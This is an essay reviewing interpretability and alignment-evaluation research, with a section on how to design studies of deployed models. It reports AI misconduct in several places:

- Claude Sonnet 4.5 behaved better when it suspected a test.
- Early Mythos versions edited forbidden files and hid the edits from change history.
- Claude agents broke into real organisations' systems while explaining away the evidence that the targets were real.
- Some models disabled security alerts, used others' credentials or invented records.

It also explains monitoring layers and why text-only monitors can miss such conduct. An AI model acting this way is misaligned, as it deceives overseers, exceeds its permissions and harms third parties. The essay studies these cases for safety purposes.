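A developer studying its own model can use every saved version, all the training data, and records of its behaviour in testing. But unlike the organisers of an auditing game, it doesn't know in advance what there is to find. Anthropic publishes results of such work in incident reports and in system cards, the documents that developers release with a new model to describe its abilities and risks.

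### Tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic put it through simulated situations that gave it opportunities to misbehave. The model behaved very well. But in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated auditor, it wrote that it suspected a test, according to its system card.

A good test score means less if the model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. Comparing the runs in which Sonnet mentioned a test with the other runs can't show whether this was the case, because Sonnet may have suspected a test without saying so. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore tried to suppress the suspicion. They looked for directions in the activations that distinguish tests from ordinary use, and steered against them while Sonnet took the tests again. In one experiment, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about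 8%.

This result fits the idea that Sonnet behaved well partly because it suspected a test, but steering can also damage a model's judgement in general. To check for this, researchers need to steer with random vectors of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

The direction may also represent more than the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Tests of this kind often contain blatantly harmful requests, while ordinary conversations rarely do, so a direction calculated from the difference between them may include the recognition of harm. A model that is worse at recognising harm will do more harm. Researchers could avoid this problem by calculating the direction only from harmless prompts, half of them obviously artificial and half realistic.

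The 8% also does not estimate how often Sonnet misbehaves in real use, because the situations were extreme and the steering put the model in an artificial state. The finding is still important because the original 0% depended on something that might be absent outside a test.

Suspicion can also make models score worse in tests than they behave in production. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what an evaluator wants, a habit the company calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. The gap may be partly explained by what a model thinks a test is for, since a model that takes a test for a hacking puzzle might treat a warning as an obstacle to get round. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in production, so the scores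 were useful for comparing models even though they did not show how often any one model would respect warnings in production.

### Replies in the wrong language

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words. In one example, the user's message was in English, but the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user before the model had written any Russian.

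This helped the researchers find training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. A model can do well on such examples by guessing the user's native language from small clues and replying in it, so the strange behaviour was an understandable result of training on faulty data.

The training examples exist whether or not the descriptions are accurate, so finding them is better evidence for the method than a plausible description alone. The evidence would be stronger still if retraining the model without those examples removed the fault. The researchers also may not have needed activations, because software that compares the language of each question with the language of its answer could have found the same examples, if somebody had thought to run it.

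### Concealment in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes rare cases in which early versions took actions without permission and then appeared to hide them. One version found a way to edit files it was not allowed to edit, then made sure the edits would not appear in the project's change history.

Anthropic examined the activations from such cases and found active features that it associates with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. It concluded that these versions' internal activity represented their actions as deceptive, even when their written reasoning did not make this clear.

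The features make it less likely that the model hid the edits without representing that it was hiding them. They are weaker evidence about why it hid them. A concealment feature may activate on any text about hiding things, such as a detective story, so it may have activated here only because the model was writing code that hid something. To find out whether the feature contributed to the decision, researchers would have to reduce its activation and see whether the model still hid the edits.

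A null control would also help, to test whether the same features are active during legitimate programming work, such as deleting temporary files or keeping passwords out of a log. If they are, their presence in the suspicious cases means much less.

These cases are findings about an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic trained further before giving it to selected partners. They show what one stage of training produced, which helps a developer decide what to change next.

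### Four attacks on real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations without permission. In September, it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises from the same evaluation partner, in which the models had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. They were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The table uses figures from SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

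| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke its practice target, then took over a third party's machine | When asked later, it called the machine a target built for the exercise (79%) or a real one that belonged to the exercise (21%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's | It acknowledged a real environment 89% of the time, but claimed to have permission 75% of the time |
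| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which was installed 15 times, and used stolen credentials to enter a database | In reruns, it treated results from its tools as simulated (72%) or real (1%), or ignored the question (27%) |
| Internal research model | Attacked machines at nearby network addresses after its target shut down | It concluded that it was not on the real internet, and did so again in 75% of reruns |

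In a method called resampling, researchers take a transcript up to a chosen point, place the model in a simulated copy of the situation, and let it continue many times to see how often it acts the same way. They can also change the transcript first to see whether the behaviour changes. This is an intervention on the input, so it needs no access to activations.

Anthropic attributes the attacks mainly to recklessness and to what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its target is real. The strongest support comes from Mythos 5, which treated its tools' results as real only 1% of the time in the reruns. Separate copies that saw the same results in isolation labelled 79% as real. The copies had the same weights, so something about the long pursuit of the goal must have changed how the model treated the evidence.

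Giving Mythos 5 stronger evidence made little difference. In 10% of the unmodified reruns and 17% of those with the stronger evidence, it acknowledged that it might be harming real systems. But when the researchers told it directly that its actions affected the real internet, it never carried out the attack.

These results have two possible explanations. The model's activations may have represented the target as real while the model argued otherwise in its written reasoning. That reasoning would then be a rationalisation, and relying on a monitor that reads only text would be unsafe. Alternatively, the goal may have kept the model from recognising that the target was real, in which case its written reasoning honestly reflected its mistake. The direct warning would have worked in either case, by removing the excuse or by correcting the error.

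Activations might help tell these explanations apart. Researchers could train a probe on other tasks to distinguish real systems from simulated ones, then apply it to the activations from the attack. They would also have to test the probe on the separate copies that recognised the evidence, to check that it works on this material. Even a clear result would show only an association until an intervention showed that the model used the information.

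Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that his team has invested significantly in them. But every percentage above comes from text that the models wrote during the attack, in the reruns or when researchers questioned them afterwards. Mythos 5 gave the simulation as its reason 56% of the time. This may have been its actual reason, but Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 shows that a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong.

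Anthropic also searched its training environments for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive cause. With the wrong-language replies, a mismatch between the languages of a question and its answer is easy to recognise once somebody looks for it, but a tendency to explain away evidence might come from thousands of exercises that rewarded persistence, none of them faulty by itself.

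The configuration error can't explain everything either. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Newer models seem to do better. SC Media reports that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 backed away from harmful actions more often when Anthropic resampled the original incidents. However, newer models may also be better at recognising a simulated rerun.

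### What OpenAI and Google do with activations

OpenAI describes three ways of measuring alignment, none of which requires access to a model's activations. The company runs fixed tests for known faults, observes models during training and use, and has AI agents search for conditions in which a model misbehaves. While observing internal use, OpenAI found an agent that had disabled security alerts. The user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it had applied the instruction to the alerts as well. The agents that search for faults have found models that used other people's credentials and models that invented records to replace lost ones.

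OpenAI uses activations to monitor its own agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally human responders.

Probes suit the first layer because they take little compute. The model already calculates its activations, so a linear probe adds only one short sum, while a reviewing model has to process the whole text. However, later layers usually receive only what the first one passes on. If a probe catches 80% of the serious cases, the system catches only 80% even if every later layer is perfect. Developers should therefore tolerate many false alarms from the first layer if that reduces the number of cases it misses.

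János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their work had informed the use of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. They tested probes that detect requests related to cyberattacks and found that existing designs often failed when the input was much longer than the training examples. Combining a probe with a language model that checks uncertain cases gave good accuracy with little computation.

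These uses of activations are less ambitious than Anthropic's investigations. A probe can flag a conversation that resembles earlier misuse, but it can't explain why a model acted as it did. However, developers can count how often a probe is right, while an explanation of a single incident is much harder to check.

### Why two companies changed their aims

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out a model's complete mechanism, to more practical work. The team now aims to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well and where its skills are most useful, and to measure its progress with experiments.

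Much of the team's concern is about future models, which nobody can study yet, so it uses proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for the real goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, cites the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as an example. The real goal is to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the proxy task is to suppress the signs of suspicion in a current model. Simple steering did this better than more complex methods.

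The DeepMind team wants researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when these fail. It still allows projects that start from curiosity, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers set a time limit and then use a proxy task to check whether they have found anything useful.

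Nanda had lowered his expectations some months earlier. Introducing an interview from July 2025, Wiblin describes Nanda's hope that a tool that picks up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be enough to get by when combined with other techniques. How reassuring this is depends on which concepts fall in the 10% that the tool can't detect at all, since repeated checks don't help with those. For a concept that it detects 90% of the time, the chance of missing it five times in a row is one in 100,000 if the misses are independent.

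Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. His team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how they interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, but still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

One reason is that Anthropic needs explanations of unwanted behaviour now, including the cyberattacks and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

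I think the second reason is stronger. The assessment of the four attacks relied heavily on what the models wrote, and an equally careful study of a model that writes less would reveal less. Developers therefore need methods that work on activations, but they may not have them yet. When auditors had no access to the training data, natural language autoencoders seldom led them to the retrained Haiku's hidden objective.

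### The case for taking the whole model apart

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can plan the most important discoveries around their uses. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. If they had considered only plans that seemed likely to work within ten years, they might have studied something else.

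*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects on more practical grounds that interpretability takes more resources than methods that use only inputs and outputs, and its results have to compete with theirs. If researchers judge projects by this comparison, those that score well will survive whether or not they produce any understanding. The paper argues that understanding and performance can't remain separate standards, because "the metric one eats the other". It considers natural language autoencoders a failure by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a description, and the description may be invented.

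Better results on a proxy task can also stop reflecting progress towards the goal without anyone noticing. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 40 of 100 runs and mentions this in 30 of those 40. Steering along one direction cuts the suspicions to 20 and the mentions to 15. Steering along another cuts the mentions to 5 but leaves the suspicions at 40. Researchers who count mentions will prefer the second direction, although the model still suspects a test as often as it did before.

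Even without steering, mentions of suspected testing can fall while suspicion rises. If one model suspects a test in 40 runs and mentions it in 30, and the next suspects a test in 60 but mentions it in only 10, mentions have fallen by two-thirds while suspicion has risen by half. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so this is a realistic danger for any proxy that depends on text.

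The DeepMind team recognises the problem and sensibly advises researchers to look regularly for ways their proxies could fail, but doesn't say when to look or how a failure would show up. One way to detect a failure is to keep a second measure that would probably fail differently. For example, OpenAI's comparison of tests with production can reveal a gap that test scores alone would not show. A second measure can also drift, but if two measures that used to agree diverge, researchers at least know that something is wrong.

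If complete reverse-engineering worked, researchers would not need proxies. They would know how a model makes decisions and could look for faults that nobody had thought to test for. Cammarata thinks this is more realistic than most of the field believes. He argues that researchers can study a network's neurons and circuits directly and use AI agents to run the experiments. In his work on image models, changing the architecture but not the size or training data raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99%.

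According to Astral Codex Ten, earlier methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, which gives reason to doubt that reverse engineering will succeed. Many researchers still think it is worth attempting, and Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time.

I think a developer releasing a model next month has little choice but to be pragmatic, because a complete explanation of the model will not be ready in time. That deadline is a poor reason for the whole field to do the same. If every team works on faults that current tests can measure, nobody will develop methods for the faults those tests miss.

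### When the developer is the investigator

Anthropic's investigations have a great advantage over most other studies of language models because they examine real faults in very capable models, with full access to weights, training data and transcripts. No outside team could have connected the wrong-language replies to Anthropic's private data. The main weakness of these investigations is that Anthropic selects the few cases it reports, and readers usually don't know how many others it examined or how often the same features appear in harmless runs.

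Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the work, and several of the most striking findings concern early versions that the company never released. If another team thinks that a "concealment" feature really detects file deletion, it can't run the model to check.

Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. In a list of criticisms that Zvi reproduces, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objects to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the attacks were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from this letter, and in its September assessment it named recklessness and biased reasoning as the main causes. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

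These attacks could not have happened without the configuration error, because the models needed internet access to reach the organisations. They also depended on the models' reasoning, since a model that recognised a real system and stopped would have done little damage. A company that faces lawsuits and new laws has an obvious reason to emphasise the configuration error. It can also choose milder technical terms. For example, "biased reasoning" sounds less serious than "self-deception", though the transcripts might support either.

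An outsider can't easily tell in which direction a developer's report is biased. A developer may play down what it finds, but Anthropic published many details that reflect badly on its models, and a company can also benefit from appearing candid or from making its products seem powerful. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that companies which try to use such incidents for marketing are "playing with fire".

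Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan selected, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

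The second search was much larger, but it also relied on one of Anthropic's models to judge the conduct of related models. If Claude tends to explain away evidence that a system is real, it may do the same when it reviews a transcript. The copies of Mythos 5 that judged the evidence in isolation did much better than the copy carrying out the attack, which suggests that a reviewer is less prone to this error. They still failed to label about a fifth of the results as real.

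Anthropic has since signed an agreement that lets METR investigate the four incidents independently. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

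## What reviews and repetitions of published studies have found

METR's agreement with Anthropic allows an outside check of one company's account of four incidents. Other researchers have checked many studies of language models. Some compare the wording of published claims with the evidence for them, and others repeat an analysis on more models to see whether the result holds. Their work gives a rough idea of how much to trust a typical finding, although most of the percentages they report have wide margins of error.

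### How 50 papers word their claims

The largest check of wording is a pilot count by Joshi and colleagues from February 2026. It covers 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals published from 2021 to 2026. They chose the papers to include the main types of method, but without a formal sampling scheme.

They gave each claim two grades on Pearl's ladder, where 1 stands for association, 2 for intervention and 3 for counterfactual. The method grade depends on what the researchers did. A probe gets 1, activation patching, ablation and steering get 2, and a test that rules out every alternative gets 3. The claim grade depends on the words. "Predicts" and "correlates with" get 1, "mediates" and "causally affects" get 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" get 3. The two grades are then compared:

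gap = max(0, claim grade − method grade)

If a team has trained a probe for verb tense and writes that the model "encodes" tense, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. If the team instead writes that tense "is decodable" from the activations, the gap is 0. A claim such as "these heads copy the name to the output" has a gap of 1 if it is based on patching.

One claim was purely conceptual, which left 185 to grade. Of these, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one and 23 had a gap of two. The wording could be read as stronger than the evidence in 99 of the 185 claims, or 53.5%, with a margin of error from about 44% to 63%. The share was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so a lack of space doesn't explain the gaps. This share averaged 64% in papers on circuits and 35% in papers on practical applications.

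Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to treat these figures as evidence that the findings are unreliable. They measured how a reader might interpret the wording, not what the researchers meant or whether they were right. A cautious phrase such as "may encode" got the same grade as "encodes". "The circuit" may mean the circuit that the team found, without implying that it is the only one. Without the 12 claims whose gap depends entirely on such conventions, the share of claims with a gap falls to 47%. One study in the sample was graded as having a gap because it claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, but several groups have since replicated its findings.

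The vocabulary is unsettled even within their own paper. A checklist at the end, meant to help researchers word their claims, lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, but the grading rules put "encodes" at the top of the ladder. Under the checklist, a probe is enough to justify the word, and the claim about verb tense would have no gap.

The graders were language models, which adds more uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the main grades with some human oversight. Seven models, including Opus again, then graded the same claims from fixed instructions. The team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

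α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with each other was 0.66 on the method grades and 0.56 on the claim grades, the latter below the threshold of 0.6 that the team had set in advance. All seven models gave the same claim grade in about a third of cases.

The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% when DeepSeek V3 graded them to 66% when Mistral Large did. Even when Opus graded them using the fixed instructions, the share was only 42%. Joshi and colleagues describe 47% to 54% as the robust result, but that range reflects only how they treat conventional phrases, which matters less than the choice of grader. We can be fairly confident that strong wording is common in these papers, but not that it affects more than half of the claims.

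### The missing replication rate

The same team searched for attempts to replicate each finding in published replications, sections of later papers, corrections by the original researchers, and discussions on code-sharing sites and forums. They recorded whether the finding had replicated fully, partly or not at all, or whether they had found no attempt.

The study's key findings don't include a replication rate, which could have been its most useful number. The part of the analysis script that would compare replication results is disabled. The paper describes individual successes, including Chaudhary and Geiger's evaluation of sparse autoencoders, which agrees with independent evaluations, but a few examples can't show how often replications fail.

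A low failure rate would also be hard to interpret without knowing how many findings researchers had tried to replicate. If they tried to replicate 10 of 100 findings and failed with one, the failure rate would be 10%, but 90 findings would remain unchecked. Many findings may be unchecked in this field, since it mostly rewards new methods.

### Four ways a result can mislead

A carefully worded claim can still come from a badly designed study. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, apply four types of validity from the social sciences to research on how training choices affect a model. The same threats to validity arise in research on what happens inside a model.

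- **Statistical validity** is about whether the sample is large enough for a reliable estimate. A model's training data can have thousands of components, while few training runs are fully documented. Researchers who compare public models therefore have too few cases to estimate what each component does.
- **Internal validity** is about whether the supposed cause produced the effect. Newer models reach a given test score with less computing power, which might be due to better architectures. But developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles the tests, so either change could explain the improvement.
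- **External validity** is about whether the result holds for the model of interest. One team accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. In other research, conclusions about which data to use broke down when the training settings changed.
- **Construct validity** is about whether the experiment measures what the question asks. To find out how much private text a model leaks, researchers often fine-tune it on that text several times, although pretraining would typically include the text once. Repetition increases memorisation, so these experiments tend to overestimate the leakage.

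Research on model internals has examples of all four problems. A test of Claude Opus 4.7 used a small sample of ten groups of features. An activation that predicts refusal may track harmfulness rather than refusal itself. A circuit found in GPT-2 small may not exist in Claude, and a score for features means little if an untrained network scores as well.

König and colleagues conclude that every easier substitute for the ideal experiment depends on assumptions that may be false. They also point out that experiments on small models can't by themselves show whether a result extends to large ones, so researchers have to run at least some experiments at the larger size. For example, repeatedly confirming a circuit in GPT-2 small doesn't show whether larger models have it too.

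### Grading four families of methods

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) set three standards that interpretability claims must meet to help evaluate models, alongside tests of their outputs. A claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and small changes don't make it disappear. It must also be predictive, meaning that researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave in untested conditions.

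They explain why these standards matter with the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. One neuron seems to cause this choice. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might detect either doctors or men. If it detects doctors, the model is choosing a gender based on profession. If it detects men, its activity is no evidence of bias. Both readings fit the training text, but they imply different responses to a sentence that mentions a male nurse, so that sentence would help to decide between them.

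Their grades for four families of methods are as follows:

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model is a network trained to predict concepts chosen by experts and base its answer on them. In one study, such a model assessed knee arthritis from X-rays much better after experts edited the concepts it had predicted. The method needs labelled concepts, which rarely transfer from one task to another.

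Good evidence supports the low grade for autoencoders on reproducibility. Lee and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which a refusal feature found on chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. They also cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, whose title states that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

The "yes" for probes is harder to defend. Lee and colleagues want a reproducible finding to hold on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. But Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini often failed on long inputs, and Joshi and colleagues cite other probes that failed when the data changed. A probe may be reproducible only in the weaker sense of giving the same result each time on the same kind of text.

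The grades are the team's own judgements, with no scoring rules that another group could apply. The table also has no row for activation patching or circuit analysis, which provide much of the causal evidence in the field. The table is more useful as a list of standards than as a ranking of methods.

### What researchers admit about their own papers

Researchers often know where their results might not apply. For *What Limits Us?* (2026), Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues collected the limitations sections of 16,067 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort the limitations by type. On a sample of 150 papers, its labels differed from the human coders' labels about as much as the coders' labels differed from each other.

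Researchers acknowledged that their study's scope was limited in about 30% of the sections in 2020 and more than 65% by 2025. Within this group, the fastest-growing topic was model size. Researchers typically noted that they had tested only certain models and that the results might not hold for larger ones.

Some of this rise may come from EMNLP making limitations sections compulsory in 2022. Fewer than 10% of papers had one before then, so the early figures cover only the few papers that included one voluntarily. Large language models also spread around the same time, which gave researchers a new reason to mention size. Thaeprasit and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations.

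Papers with no authors from large companies reported limited scope more often (63.6%) than papers written entirely at large companies (56.6%). This may be partly because university researchers can only afford to test fewer or smaller models, but the study doesn't establish the reason.

The 65% figure covers all language-processing research, not studies of model internals specifically. It also measures only what researchers disclose, and a paper that mentions no problem may still have one. In 2025, 90 papers had a limitations section that contained no explicit limitation. Some of them described an untested case only as an idea for future work.

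*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, criticises most circuit analysis for examining a single model, and often a single saved version of it. Whether this matters depends on how much circuits differ between models.

### What it means for two models to share a circuit

Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that when researchers find a circuit in one model, such as GPT-2, they have no good way to tell which other models have it, partly because the field hasn't settled what counts as the same circuit.

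Matching heads across models by layer and head number won't work, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If head 1 in layer 3 detects repeated names in one model, head 5 in that layer might do so in a second model with the same design and training data. This difference would not matter to how the models work.

Trott proposes five ways parts of two models might correspond. The table applies them to induction heads, which detect an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely after the next "Marie".

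| Respect | What would match | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The parts do the same job | Models of various sizes have heads that fit the definition |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training | They follow similar paths during training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | They tend to appear at similar relative depths |
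| Relational | They work with the same kinds of parts | They depend on heads that attend to the previous token |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations | Trott cites none |

Two circuits must at least match in function to count as the same. The other four kinds of match can strengthen the case or show which details of a finding carry over. For example, a study might be right that large models have induction heads but wrong about which layer they are in.

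Trott argues that generalisation would be necessary even if software could quickly find the circuits in every new model, because people would still need a way to describe how those circuits resemble each other. Without one, they would have a separate description of each model and little idea of what to expect from the next.

### One kind of attention head in 36 models

Trott tested these ideas on heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Each size has nine versions with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the starting weights.

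For each head, he calculated the average share of attention that went from a token to the one before it:

R = (A(2→1) + A(3→2) + … + A(n→n−1)) / (n − 1)

Here A is the share of attention and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. If a head gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention to the previous token at the last three tokens of a four-token sentence, its score is 0.8. Trott calculated this score on English stories for 16 saved stages of each model's training.

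The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all 36 models. Their scores began to rise sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variance in the highest score in each model.

The location of previous-token heads varied more than their timing. In the smallest models, the strongest heads usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Location was even less consistent across models of different sizes, although later layers generally attended less to the previous token. Using another measure of attention also changed Trott's results for location, but not for timing.

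In larger models, the heads developed slightly earlier, and the scores rose faster and peaked higher. The curves of two models of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes.

These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that start near zero, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. For example, scores of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 at five stages have a correlation of 0.97 with scores of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, although the second model is well behind at the third stage. The shared timing of the rise is better evidence that the models develop alike.

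Trott acknowledges that the study measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. Two heads with the same attention pattern could pass on different information, so the results don't establish the functional match he considers essential.

### More complicated jobs and other families

A related study, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) by Pamela Rivière and Trott, examines attention heads that help a model work out the meaning of ambiguous words. Across random seeds of the smallest Pythia model, this ability developed in much the same way, but the layer with the most important heads varied. They also repeated the full set of analyses on the version with 410 million weights.

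The two studies agree that similar behaviour does not guarantee a similar location, but they share an author and a family of models, so this is not fully independent confirmation. A 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which Trott cites, followed several circuits through training and found that their development was fairly well aligned across Pythia sizes. Other work he cites found that several specialised circuits start to form after about 2 to 10 billion tokens of training.

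Evidence from different model families is patchier. Zhang and colleagues reported similar circuit structures in models trained on different languages. Attention heads with similar roles also helped Qwen, Llama and Gemma models detect injected concepts. However, the layer where refusal signals began differed even between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Models may therefore share a general arrangement but have its parts in different places.

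The largest model in Trott's comparison has 410 million weights, and Qwen3-32B has almost 80 times as many. Larger Pythia models resembled each other more closely in timing. It would be encouraging if this trend continued at that scale, but four sizes from one family are weak evidence that it does, particularly for chat models, which get further training that the Pythia models did not have.

Training history can also change how we interpret a neuron. Researchers once hoped to understand networks through neurons that respond to a single class of output. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* cites 2021 work by Leavitt and Morcos that found such neurons damaged performance, and describes their selectivity as a side effect of training.

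### When the same analysis gives a different answer

Results can change even when the model stays the same. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports an experiment on attention heads involved in induction. As a control, the researchers switched off randomly chosen heads, taking the same number from each layer as in the group they were studying. If the studied heads were specifically important, switching off random ones should have had little effect.

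On Pythia 1B, the first random choice of heads to remove gave a higher score on the induction test than any of the eight tried after it. It raised the score from 4.05% to 36.05%, while the other eight averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. The first result alone would have suggested that removing almost any heads from those layers has a large effect. On OLMo 1B, a model of similar size from another family, the first choice gave 0.90% and the next eight averaged 1.12%. The first choice was representative there, but the researchers couldn't have known that without trying more.

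The computer used can itself affect the results. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests ways to detect interventions that produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism, like the patches that Makelov's team studied. It measures success with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

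When the researchers reran the code for one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, several of these values changed by up to 0.21. A change that large could turn a good detector (0.86) into a fairly poor one (0.65). The steps that search for directions in the activations gave different results on the two machines. Averages varied much less, and changing the random seed on the three larger models did not alter any of the main conclusions. The researchers therefore report only averages over many experiments.

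AI agents could make such repetitions easier, but they also make mistakes. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a system that checks other AI agents' interpretability work and reruns their code. One of those agents had tried to replicate the analysis of the sentence about Mary and John, and concluded that the evidence strongly supported its circuit even though it had measured the circuit's performance at −4.2%.

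Another agent studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. Three repetitions all gave 0.72, so the original figure was not reproducible, even though the new one was higher. These errors come from AI agents' reports, so they can't be used to estimate how often published papers contain similar ones. The first agent's mistake was in its conclusion, so checking that the code runs successfully is not enough.

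### How common the weaknesses are

The evidence is much better at showing that a weakness exists than at showing how many studies have it.

| Weakness | Evidence | How common it is | How sure we can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording that can be read as stronger than the evidence | Joshi and colleagues graded claims from 50 papers | 53.5% of claims in the main count; 34% to 66% depending on the grader | Fairly sure that it is common, unsure of the share and of how often it misleads readers |
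| Too few models tested | *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* on circuits; Thaeprasit and colleagues on language processing in general | Most circuit studies by the first account; over 65% of language-processing papers in 2025 reported some limit on scope | Fairly sure for circuits, but the 65% includes other limits and other subjects |
| Locations that change with the random seed | Trott and *Start Making Sense(s)* | Found for two kinds of attention head in Pythia models | Fairly sure for small models, unsure for deployed ones |
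| Controls that depend on one random choice | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* tried eight more choices on two models | A serious problem on one of the two | Sure that it can happen, with no estimate for the field |
| Scores that change with the hardware | *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* repeated one GPT-2 experiment | Unknown | Sure for that experiment only |
| Methods that fall short of scientific standards | Lee and colleagues graded four families | None of the four met all three standards | Unsure, because the grades are one team's judgement |
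| Findings that fail to replicate | Joshi and colleagues searched for attempts and describe some successes | Unknown | Very unsure, because there is no overall rate |

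## How to design a study of one deployed model

Researchers can avoid most of these weaknesses by making a few decisions before they see any results. Suppose a team wants to know what makes Qwen3-32B respond that it doesn't know the answer to a question. Lindsey and colleagues traced one possible mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features that promote declining seemed to be active by default and features for familiar names suppressed them. Haiku gave basketball as Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, a person the researchers had invented. The team wants to find out whether Qwen3-32B uses a similar mechanism, and on what share of questions.

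### Fixing the model and its settings

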